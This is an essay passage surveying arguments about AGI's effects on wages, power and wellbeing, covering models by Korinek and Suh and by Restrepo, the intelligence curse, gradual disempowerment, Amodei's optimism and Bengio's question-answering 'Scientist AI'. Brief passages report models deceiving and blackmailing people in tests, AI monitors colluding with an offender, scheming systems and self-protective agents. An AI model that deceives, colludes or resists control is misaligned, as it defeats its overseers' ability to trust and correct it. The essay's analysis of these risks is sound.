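*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) turns the wage argument into a formal model. The model divides all work into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, that require different amounts of computing. At any moment, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity as well as people can. That level rises steadily, whatever happens to wages. The tasks complement one another, so having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

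In this model, workers earn more than the capital that could replace them as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the condition holds until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that point there are too many workers for the tasks that still need a person, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital.

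With a fixed amount of capital, wages first rise as machines take over tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, but later they fall. In an example with ten units of capital per unit of labour, Korinek and Suh find that wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85%.

Investment helps workers because more capital makes labour scarcer again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise forever if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they rise fastest at 9%. Above 18%, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there. These percentages depend on the values chosen for the simulations and are not forecasts.

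Wages also keep rising only if people never run out of harder tasks. If human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because brains are finite, machines will eventually reach it, and wages will collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to reach that maximum, wages collapse before machines can do everything. In one where they take five years, wages collapse after about three. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that wages can also fall without full automation if automation moves too fast. In one such simulation, they collapse and then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

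Other assumptions change the result. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, automation eventually outpaces investment and wages sink to the return on capital, even if some tasks always remain for people. If AI automates research, productivity may grow fast enough to lift wages after a collapse. Society could also reserve jobs such as judge or priest for people, or slow automation. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could keep wages growing, but that the economy would eventually forgo almost all of its potential output.

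Their model can't show that most people would be poor, because it contains a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. When wages collapse, the household gains far more income from its capital than it loses in wages, and output then grows by 18% a year. The harm appears only when some people own the capital and others have only their wages.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds a similar ceiling on wages by a different argument. He assumes that enough computing power can reproduce any kind of work, including physical work and therapy, that the world's computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which people value but which the economy can grow without. Under these assumptions, computers eventually do all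 the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay human. In both kinds of work, nobody earns more than it would cost to replace them with computing power. Growth then depends on computing power and no longer on human labour, which is how Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) summarise his answer in *Discussion*.

The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, can't exceed

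H / (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everyone's work. As Q grows, the labour share approaches zero. It may have a long way to go. Restrepo takes a person's work to be worth between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and he puts the world's computers at about 10²¹, from an estimate for early 2023. Even at the low figure, eight billion people come to 8 × 10²⁴. Computing power would have to grow 8,000-fold from that level before the formula forced the labour share down to even a half. But Restrepo cites an estimate that it could one day reach 10⁵⁴, and by then the labour share would be negligible.

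Workers can still earn good wages when their share of income shrinks, if total income is growing. Restrepo argues that AGI couldn't reduce workers' total pay, because a group of them could always set up a zone without AGI and go on producing as before. If they earned less outside the zone than inside it, the economy would gain by moving them in.

Restrepo's guarantee holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, since a zone that also needs land and energy has to buy them at prices set by the AGI economy. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of both. The guarantee also covers only workers' total pay, so a surgeon could lose the premium for her rare skill while others gained, and it compares that total with pay in an economy that has no computing power at all. Korinek and Suh's basic model has the same floor, because a worker whose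 every task machines can do earns exactly what a worker earned before there was any automation. She loses the extra pay that partial automation had brought her, which may be most of a modern wage.

### The intelligence curse

Governments could largely make up for low wages by taxing the owners of AGI and paying everyone a basic income, but Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that they would have enough reason to keep doing this. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. They argue that governments and firms invest in people largely because they need them, and that AGI would end that need.

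A modern government needs skilled workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to carry out its orders. This gives it a selfish reason to pay for schools and hospitals, and to stay on tolerable terms with the public. If most of its revenue came from a few AI firms, schools would cost the government money and bring in none. Kulveit and colleagues add that if machines did the policing and fighting, rulers would no longer have to worry that their own forces might refuse an order. Carvalho expects economic and political elites to have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income.

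*The benevolence of the butcher*, another forum essay, applies the argument to the owners of capital. Its title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that people owe their dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. Past machines multiplied what workers could produce but produced nothing without them, so owners needed workers, and increasingly healthy and educated ones. AGI would remove that need. The essay describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the AGI and robots, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes wouldn't hurt the owners, because they wouldn't need the strikers' labour, and a revolt would face robots that never change sides.

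The 10,000 owners in this scenario are one another's customers, and their machines can make whatever they want, which answers the frequent objection that firms need customers. A better objection is that everyone else could also trade among themselves, as people did before AGI. This is Restrepo's AGI-free zone again, and it has the same weakness, since the people in it would need farmland, water and energy that the owners might already hold. That would probably rule it out for a city of tenants, though a village with its own fields could manage.

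A government that loses a selfish reason to help people doesn't gain a reason to hurt them. It would still have voters, laws and officials with families. Governments already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners, although pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. If the premises of the intelligence curse hold, people could no longer defend their welfare by withholding their work or rising up, so it would depend on law and goodwill. Governments could then neglect people, and might be tempted to, but it isn't certain that they would.

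The forum essay considers several ways out, including a ban on robots and an AGI that nobody controls, but finds none of them satisfactory. One of its more original suggestions addresses the worry that shares in AI firms would be worthless if a handful of people commanded the machines. Every citizen would hold part of a cryptographic key, and the AGI would accept no order without the key. Thousands or millions of people acting together could block an order, but no single person could. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't work across borders. Someone would also have to choose how many people it takes to block an order, and a low number would let a small minority paralyse the country.

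### Generosity would be cheap

Readers of *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* posted two replies that challenge the whole line of argument. One conjectured that a developer with the technical ability to make an AI do what is good for one person could also make it do what is good for everyone, because both require the AI to interpret people the way they want to be interpreted. Somebody would still have to decide how to settle disagreements between people, which are greater than those within one person. But if the conjecture is right, a developer who can build an AGI that serves its owner needs no further scientific breakthrough to build one that serves humanity. The remaining problem would be the choice of whom it serves, which worried the pessimists from the start.

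The other, stronger reply is that giving everyone a comfortable life would cost the owners of AGI so little that they would probably do it unless they were actively cruel. If their machines produced 100 times what the whole world produces today, the owners could give everyone today's average income with 1% of that output. At 1,000 times, they would need only 0.1%.

If each of the 10,000 owners in the butcher essay could afford to support everyone else, only one would need to be willing. Suppose each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being that generous. The chance that at least one of them was would be more than 99.99%, compared with one in 1,000 for a single ruler. Concentrated wealth is therefore less dangerous than a dictatorship, provided the other owners don't stop the generous one.

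Even if competition punishes generosity, as a pessimist might answer, small gifts would put the giver only slightly behind. If two rival states doubled their resources every year and one gave away 1% each year, it would be only about 10% behind after ten years. Scarce land is a bigger problem. A basic income won't feed people if machines keep bidding up the price of farmland, so the owners would have to give people food and housing, or leave them the land to produce them. Population growth could also use up the gift. The reader who made the argument was unsure whether the owners would limit births or let the population grow until everyone's share was small.

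There is good reason to doubt that people would starve in a very rich world whose machines obeyed their owners, because the owners could provide for everyone at little cost to themselves. But this generosity would not give people a say, and the owners could take back whatever they had given. The same reader expected most of humanity to live in material abundance and "universe-poverty", with no control over any stars or galaxies.

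### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. In their account, this could happen even if each AI system follows its instructions and every step is legal. The owners of the systems could lose their influence too.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep an economy, a culture or a state in line with what they want. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and they also do it just by taking part. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, so firms mostly make things that people want. A state has to keep enough people content to staff its offices and its army. Even ideas have depended on people, since a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them.

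If AI systems did the work, guarded the state and spread ideas, people would lose the influence that comes from taking part. They would also have less deliberate influence, because they would have less money to spend and less work to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People wrote so much about Sydney that accounts of it entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies will adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

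Hendrycks showed how a single company might gradually delegate everything to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this delegation spreads from one institution to another. A bank might let an AI system approve its loans because customers leave banks that wait for a human signature. The bank's regulator would then need AI to keep up with thousands of such decisions, and ministers would need AI to draft suitable laws, which few of the people signing them would understand.

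Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. If the state pays everyone a basic income, people have money again but depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Giving voters more power over the government would help, but by then AI systems may shape much of what voters read and believe. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make.

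The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people control a shrinking share of the economy, though they may be richer than ever. Absolute disempowerment means they struggle to get necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment is the weakest part of the argument. It requires someone to outbid people for land and energy. If every AI system works for an owner, the money used to outbid some people belongs to other people, or to firms and states that at least formally answer to them. So either wealth has become concentrated in a few hands, as in the earlier arguments, or the owners have stopped directing what they own. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both, and also for AI systems that effectively own themselves, though a society could forbid AI self-ownership.

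People who noticed the drift could also ask their obedient AI systems to help stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that noticing won't be enough, because a firm or state that held back alone would fall behind. This is a coordination problem, which an enforceable agreement could solve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because if the process takes decades, people have decades to interrupt it, even if doing so gets harder each year.

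If people are no longer needed in the economy, the state and the culture, and nothing replaces the influence that being needed gave them, most of them will have much less influence than they do now. They need not be poor. Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment might leave quality of life no lower than it is today, but they would still consider it an enormous loss of human potential.

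## The optimistic case and what it assumes

Optimists hope AGI will cure most diseases and bring rapid growth to poor countries. The most detailed account of how this could happen comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He has a financial interest because his company sells AI, but he lays out his reasoning step by step, so readers can check it.

### A century of medicine in ten years

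Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what could happen if everything goes right. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can work alone for weeks, use a computer as an office worker does, and direct laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so a system that only matched good professionals would presumably deliver less.

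Amodei then asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In science, he says, the scarce resources include time, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, and data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and habits also slow progress, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. Intelligence can eventually loosen some of these limits, for instance by finding ways to replace experiments on live animals with cell cultures.

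These limits can greatly reduce the gains from faster thinking. Suppose scientists spend six years of a ten-year project thinking and four waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the six years to about three weeks, but the experiments still take four years, so the project is only about 2.5 times faster.

Amodei expects a bigger speed-up from running many projects at once. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks most of them don't depend on one another. If so, ten times as many four-year projects would yield ten times as many discoveries, though each would still take four years. But five discoveries that each depended on the last would still take 20 years. This is roughly why he expects 50 to 100 years of progress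 in five to ten years, but doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one.

The argument works only if discovery is limited by a shortage of talented people rather than by the pace of experiments. Amodei points out that the same few researchers often make several discoveries, and that many discoveries could have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This is decent evidence that scientists overlook good ideas, but weaker evidence that there are enough overlooked ideas for a century's worth of progress. An AI might use up the easy ones quickly and then have to wait for new data. Researchers who succeed repeatedly may also do so partly because they have better laboratories and more money.

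New drugs must then pass clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a lot of patients to detect a small effect. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a trial of a drug that works five times as well needs only about a 25th as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. But a large benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. A trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

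Amodei's forecasts include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Some of these go beyond speeding up existing trends. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. Fifty years at that rate would cut them by 64% and a century by 87%, so to reach 95% AI would have to do more than deliver a century of such progress early. The lifespan forecast is shakier. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century mostly because fewer children died, and doubling it again would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still relies on the trend.

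He is less confident about economics and politics. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, which over ten years would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa from $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's today. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy, because it also helps autocrats spy on people and spread propaganda. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, keep chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that support it. His political optimism therefore depends on this coalition winning a race, and many pessimists think such a race will cause disaster.

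### Two other visions

Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) is more confident than Amodei's and much less detailed. Altman thinks scarce intelligence and energy have held back human progress, and he expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. Robots would build more robots and data centres, and the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but also expects the world to grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before.

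In his essay, Altman argues that people will find new things to do, and that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would regard many of today's jobs as fake. The comparison shows that people are bad at imagining future work, but not that anyone would pay them to do it. Displaced farmers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do, whereas an AGI could learn most of the new jobs too. Altman's optimism also depends on developers first solving alignment, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands. He says little about how to do either.

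*Positive visions for AI*, by the bloggers Rudolf and Florence, focuses more on how people make and keep agreements. They suggest that everyone could have an AI negotiator to search millions of jobs for the best match and bargain with the employer's AI. Countries might even avoid wars this way. Wars often start because both sides expect to win, so two governments that simulated the war and believed the result could settle without fighting. But an accurate simulation would need each side's military secrets, and a government that revealed them could lose its advantage.

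Rudolf and Florence also describe how growth might continue when populations shrink. For centuries, more people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more wealth, and more wealth fed more people. That last step no longer holds, because countries no longer have more children as they get richer. AI could replace it, with wealth paying for the energy to run more AIs and the AIs producing the ideas. They add the condition that this loop must keep benefiting people. Pessimists worry because the loop would no longer need people to keep running.

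Rudolf and Florence cite a correlation of 0.79 between countries' average income (on a log scale) and life satisfaction as evidence that growth is good for people. But rich countries also tend to have better governments, so the figure can't show how satisfied people would be in a rich country that ignored them. Rudolf and Florence see this problem, and say humanity was lucky that industrial states needed large, educated and prosperous populations, and that AGI may end that need. They hope people can control the systems and "engineer good incentives" for the society that results. Their essay is one of the better optimistic ones, and Rudolf, whose surname is Laine, later wrote one of the better pessimistic ones, *The Intelligence Curse*, with Luke Drago.

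### What Amodei added in 2026

Amodei remains hopeful in his later essays but attaches more conditions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. He rejects the claim that training inevitably makes AI systems seek power, arguing that real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing and don't pursue a single goal. He still considers misalignment a real danger, since models have deceived and blackmailed people in tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Amodei appeals to his experience of building AI when he should give a concrete argument.

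Amodei accepts much of the pessimists' economic argument. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He says comparative advantage may not protect people, because if an AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, trade between them might not be worth the trouble of arranging. He also shares the pessimists' worry that democracy may fail once the economy no longer depends on ordinary people.

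In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and that a flood of new drugs could overwhelm the system. In his first essay, he had imagined delays of about one year per drug. With a seven-year delay, a cure that an AI found in its third year would reach patients in the tenth, at the end of his compressed century. He therefore wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, once the simulations work. He also wants governments to be able to block unsafe AI models, and to provide long-term income support if job losses turn out to last. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he now wanted developers to slow down.

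### Four premises

These visions differ in detail, but all of them need roughly the same four things to be true.

1. *Alignment is good enough.* AI systems do more or less what people intend, and people can correct the failures.
2. *Intelligence is the bottleneck.* More of it brings much faster progress, despite slow experiments and scarce data.
3. *The gains spread.* Falling prices, competition or government policy carry them to most people.
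4. *Institutions survive.* Courts, elections and public services keep working through the change.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny the first premise for any superintelligence built with present methods, and Hendrycks expects competition to undermine it by favouring selfish systems. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, gives an optimist's answer. Today's models may cheat at a task or ignore common sense, but their failures are related to the task, and they generally don't pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing another. If that remains true, AI systems can police one another. Two monitors that each catch 90% of failures would together catch 99% if they worked independently, but none if they conspired with the offender. The writer admits that more capable systems could start to scheme in this way.

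Few pessimists deny the second premise, and many rely on it, because an AI would have to be very good at turning intelligence into results to defeat humanity or replace human workers. The limits Amodei lists, such as having to wait for experiments and factories, would therefore slow a hostile AI as well as a helpful one. Klotz accepts that intelligence produces cures but adds that it produces weapons at the same time.

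*The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, *The benevolence of the butcher* and *The Intelligence Curse* all deny the third premise, arguing that the owners of AGI would have little reason to share. The essay about 2030 replies that voters wouldn't put up with this, and that growth would pay for a much bigger safety net. But this reply makes the third premise depend on the fourth, which Carvalho and Kulveit and colleagues deny. The essay itself raises the concern that AI officials, unlike human ones, wouldn't leak or resign when a government told them to go after its opponents.

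The four premises aren't quite enough, because they could all hold in a world run by Kaczynski's good shepherds, who keep everyone comfortable but without purpose. Optimists must also judge that people can live well when nobody needs their work. Amodei points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't mind much. Rudolf and Florence offer the Victorian upper class as an example of people who filled their leisure with art, science and charity, but the example is awkward because Victorian aristocrats also ran the country.

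### Does commerce help?

Many pessimists blame the profit motive. Optimists answer that firms make money by selling things that work, and that competition forces them to keep prices low. There is good evidence for the second point. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell almost 300-fold, from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

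Amodei expects the same to happen with medical technology, and compares it to mobile phones, which began as luxuries for the rich and soon reached almost everyone. But many companies competed to make phones, while a patent can keep competitors away from a new drug for years. He admires CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. The first such therapy went on sale in America in 2017 for $475,000. AI could discover a hundred treatments like it without making any of them affordable unless governments or insurers paid, and cheap AI also lowers the most that workers can earn.

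Customers can reward reliability only if they notice it, and one of the best trials in education found that they may not notice if an AI system teaches them badly.

### Benefits already measured

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than the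 students who had practised without AI.

Rudolf and Florence hope that AI might match human tutoring, which they say improves results by two standard deviations. That figure is too high. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomised studies in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020) and found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations, which is still large for a school programme.

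The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. The AI group's radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, also covered cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that screening with AI was no worse, but not that it was better. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

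Evidence for AI-designed drugs is thinner. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested a drug called rentosertib against a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the drug's target and its molecule. After 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 on a placebo. But the trial split only 71 patients into four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety. Most drugs that look promising at this stage fail later.

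The software industry provides an early test of the premise that intelligence is the bottleneck. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The smaller rise in releases is what one would expect if coding were only part of the job. If coding had taken a little over a third of developers' time, writing code 2.8 times as fast and doing everything else at the old speed would raise output by 30%. More capable AI might speed up the rest of the work, but customers would have no more time to use new apps.

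Claims that AI has made discoveries are most convincing in mathematics, because other people can check a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that some results could contain errors. But many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Anyone can repeat that check, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's result and decide whether the result matters.

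Anthropic's announcement in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system is harder to assess, because a proof checker can't settle who deserves credit. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The group's work makes it more likely that the enzymes are real, but also that Claude doesn't deserve most of the credit.

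### Which reading the benefits refute

The Swedish trial is enough to refute the claim that AGI would bring no benefits. The screening software is narrow AI, but an AGI could by definition do the same mental work, and finding cancers early with fewer radiologists is useful.

Useful products don't refute the other readings (net harm, no good ending and bad bet), because a disaster that outweighs their benefits can still follow. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the products even help to cause the disaster, as people hand decisions over to AI because it makes them well. Only a future like Amodei's could refute "no good ending", and only if people could actually reach it.

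The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Häggström quotes with dismay, thinks such a future worth a considerable risk of disaster. But the benefits that narrow AI already provides should not count in favor of taking that risk. Swedish women, for example, can have AI-assisted breast screening whether or not anyone builds AGI.

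## Views in between: mixed results, and benefits without AGI

People could have cancer screening and other benefits of AI without AGI. Some writers who fear AGI want to stop short of it and get its promised benefits from more limited systems. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt, or worry that attempts to prevent one disaster will bring on another.

### Stopping before AGI

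The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects AGI to have some good effects and make some people very rich. But in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his long essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that it would also undermine society, perhaps start a world war, and lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

According to Aguirre, a race to AGI can end in only four ways: someone stops it, by agreement or by force; one side builds AGI and uses it to stop everyone else; the racers destroy one another's ability to continue; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time, after a rush that left no time to make it controllable. He thinks an outright winner is unlikely, because nuclear-armed rivals would attack before they let anyone gain that much power. This isn't certain, since the Soviet Union didn't attack the United States to end its nuclear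 monopoly of 1945 to 1949. But a government might take greater risks if it thought a rival's lead would be permanent.

Aguirre is less convincing when he cites ChatGPT's refusal to explain how to mix a poison as an early example of losing control. The refusal frustrates the user, but OpenAI trained the model to refuse and could train it to do otherwise. Aguirre is right that such safeguards do nothing about many other dangers, such as an AI system replacing a firm's whole staff, which is what the firm bought it to do.

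He accepts A. Nobody's premise that competition rewards risk, but rejects the premise that nobody can stop the race. He also allows that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AI might be good for people to live in, though it would no longer belong to them. He therefore argues that AGI is a bad bet on the present course, but leaves open the possibility of a good outcome.

Aguirre argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. A program that predicts protein shapes does so better than any chemist, but it has no other skills and takes no action. A chatbot might answer questions well on every subject but do nothing until someone asks one. Only a system with all three properties could replace people across the whole economy or outmanoeuvre a government.

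### An AI that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analyse the danger similarly in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world, and that removing any one of these would greatly reduce the risk. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and could only answer questions. They accept the premise that an AI agent (a system that acts in pursuit of goals) is likely to protect itself, but reject the assumption that advanced AI must be an agent.

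The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The weight of each theory follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L)

Here T is the theory, D is the data and L is the length of the theory in bits. A theory gains weight if it predicts the data well, and loses half its weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Bengio and colleagues hope this will keep out theories with hidden agendas, since even 10 bits of extra instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered. They say this needs more research.

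The system then averages over the theories, which makes it more cautious than a system that uses only the best one. Suppose it is checking an action that another AI proposes. It gives 80% of the weight to a theory that puts the chance of harm at 1%, and 20% to a theory that puts it at 50%. The average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%, which may be high enough to block the action. A system that used only the first theory would report a risk of 1%.

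Today's chatbots learn to imitate what people write and to give answers that people like. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data only as evidence that somebody wrote it, perhaps because it was true or perhaps because the writer had a reason to lie. It would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't pursue a plan across them. For a forecast that might change the outcome, such as one about an election, users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

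Bengio and colleagues propose a research plan, so nobody yet knows how well the whole design would work. Its estimates would be guaranteed to converge on the right probabilities only with unlimited computing power. With less, the system might never generate the correct theory, a problem human scientists also have.

### Could limited systems deliver the benefits?

A Scientist AI could probably deliver much of the medical progress that Amodei hopes for. It would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between competing theories, and people would run them. The ten-year project described earlier would take about four years with an autonomous AI. If a Scientist AI sped up the thinking just as much, but people needed an extra year to question it and set up the experiments, the project would take about five.

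The loss would be greater across science as a whole, because Amodei expects most of the speed-up to come from running many projects at once. Ten times as many projects would need many more people to manage them. Narrow agents could do some of this work, and Bengio and colleagues would allow an AI to operate laboratory robots if it couldn't do much else.

Economic growth would suffer more. A system that only answers questions can't run a factory, so it couldn't produce the abundance that Altman describes. But it also couldn't take over most people's jobs, which would protect their wages.

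Demand for autonomous systems could also lead developers to abandon limited ones. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and they expect competition to favour agents. They admit that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it, and reporting the results. They would use a second copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but a developer who wanted an agent could leave out this check. They therefore say their design must come with laws and treaties.

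Safe tools could at least make a treaty easier to keep. If AGI were worth 100 to a country and limited tools were worth 70, a country that already had the tools would gain only 30 by cheating. But a general who wanted weapons that react faster than people, or a firm that wanted to cut its payroll, would find the tools much less useful and would still be tempted to cheat.

Aguirre himself describes another way the plan could fail. He imagines a chief executive whose AI gives such good advice that she only has to click "yes, go ahead". The same could happen with a Scientist AI. Even if it had no power to act, people wouldn't be in charge if they approved whatever it recommended, and they would drift into the dependence that Kaczynski feared.

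### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think people need to stop short of AGI, because they expect AI to change the world over decades. They published *AI as Normal Technology* with Columbia University's Knight Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. They accept that AI could increase inequality, as earlier technologies have in capitalist societies. They reject the premise that AI will escape oversight and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

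Their argument rests on the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Developers first have to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and organisations may have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around it, and productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first power station.

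Mistakes slow adoption further when lives are at stake. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because learning by trial and error would have caused crashes.

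The most doubtful assumption is that AGI would face the same delays. Factory owners could ask an AGI to redesign their buildings, which electricity couldn't do. New firms could also organise themselves around AGI from the start and take customers from slower ones. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the delays come from outside the technology. An AGI might plan a new air traffic control system in an afternoon, but regulators, airlines and unions would still have to agree to it. This is a good reason to expect delays in aviation or medicine, but a weaker one in software or advertising, where a firm can change its methods without outside approval.

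AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that AI will be adopted slowly and the claim that people can control AI without first aligning it. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, since the arguments for them are largely separate. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) acknowledges this.

### How the predictions have fared

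Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities advanced quickly, so the large capability gains of 2026 don't refute them. Adoption is a better test, and so far it supports their view. In their guide, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply in 2025 once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so better design can remove some of the delay. In the study of programmers described earlier, AI raised coding activity far more than software releases, which also fits their prediction.

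The journalist Derek Thompson considers whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he agrees with them about jobs. American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This is good evidence that AI hadn't yet transformed the economy. But 20 months is too short to confirm a forecast about decades, and the early years of a rapid change could look the same.

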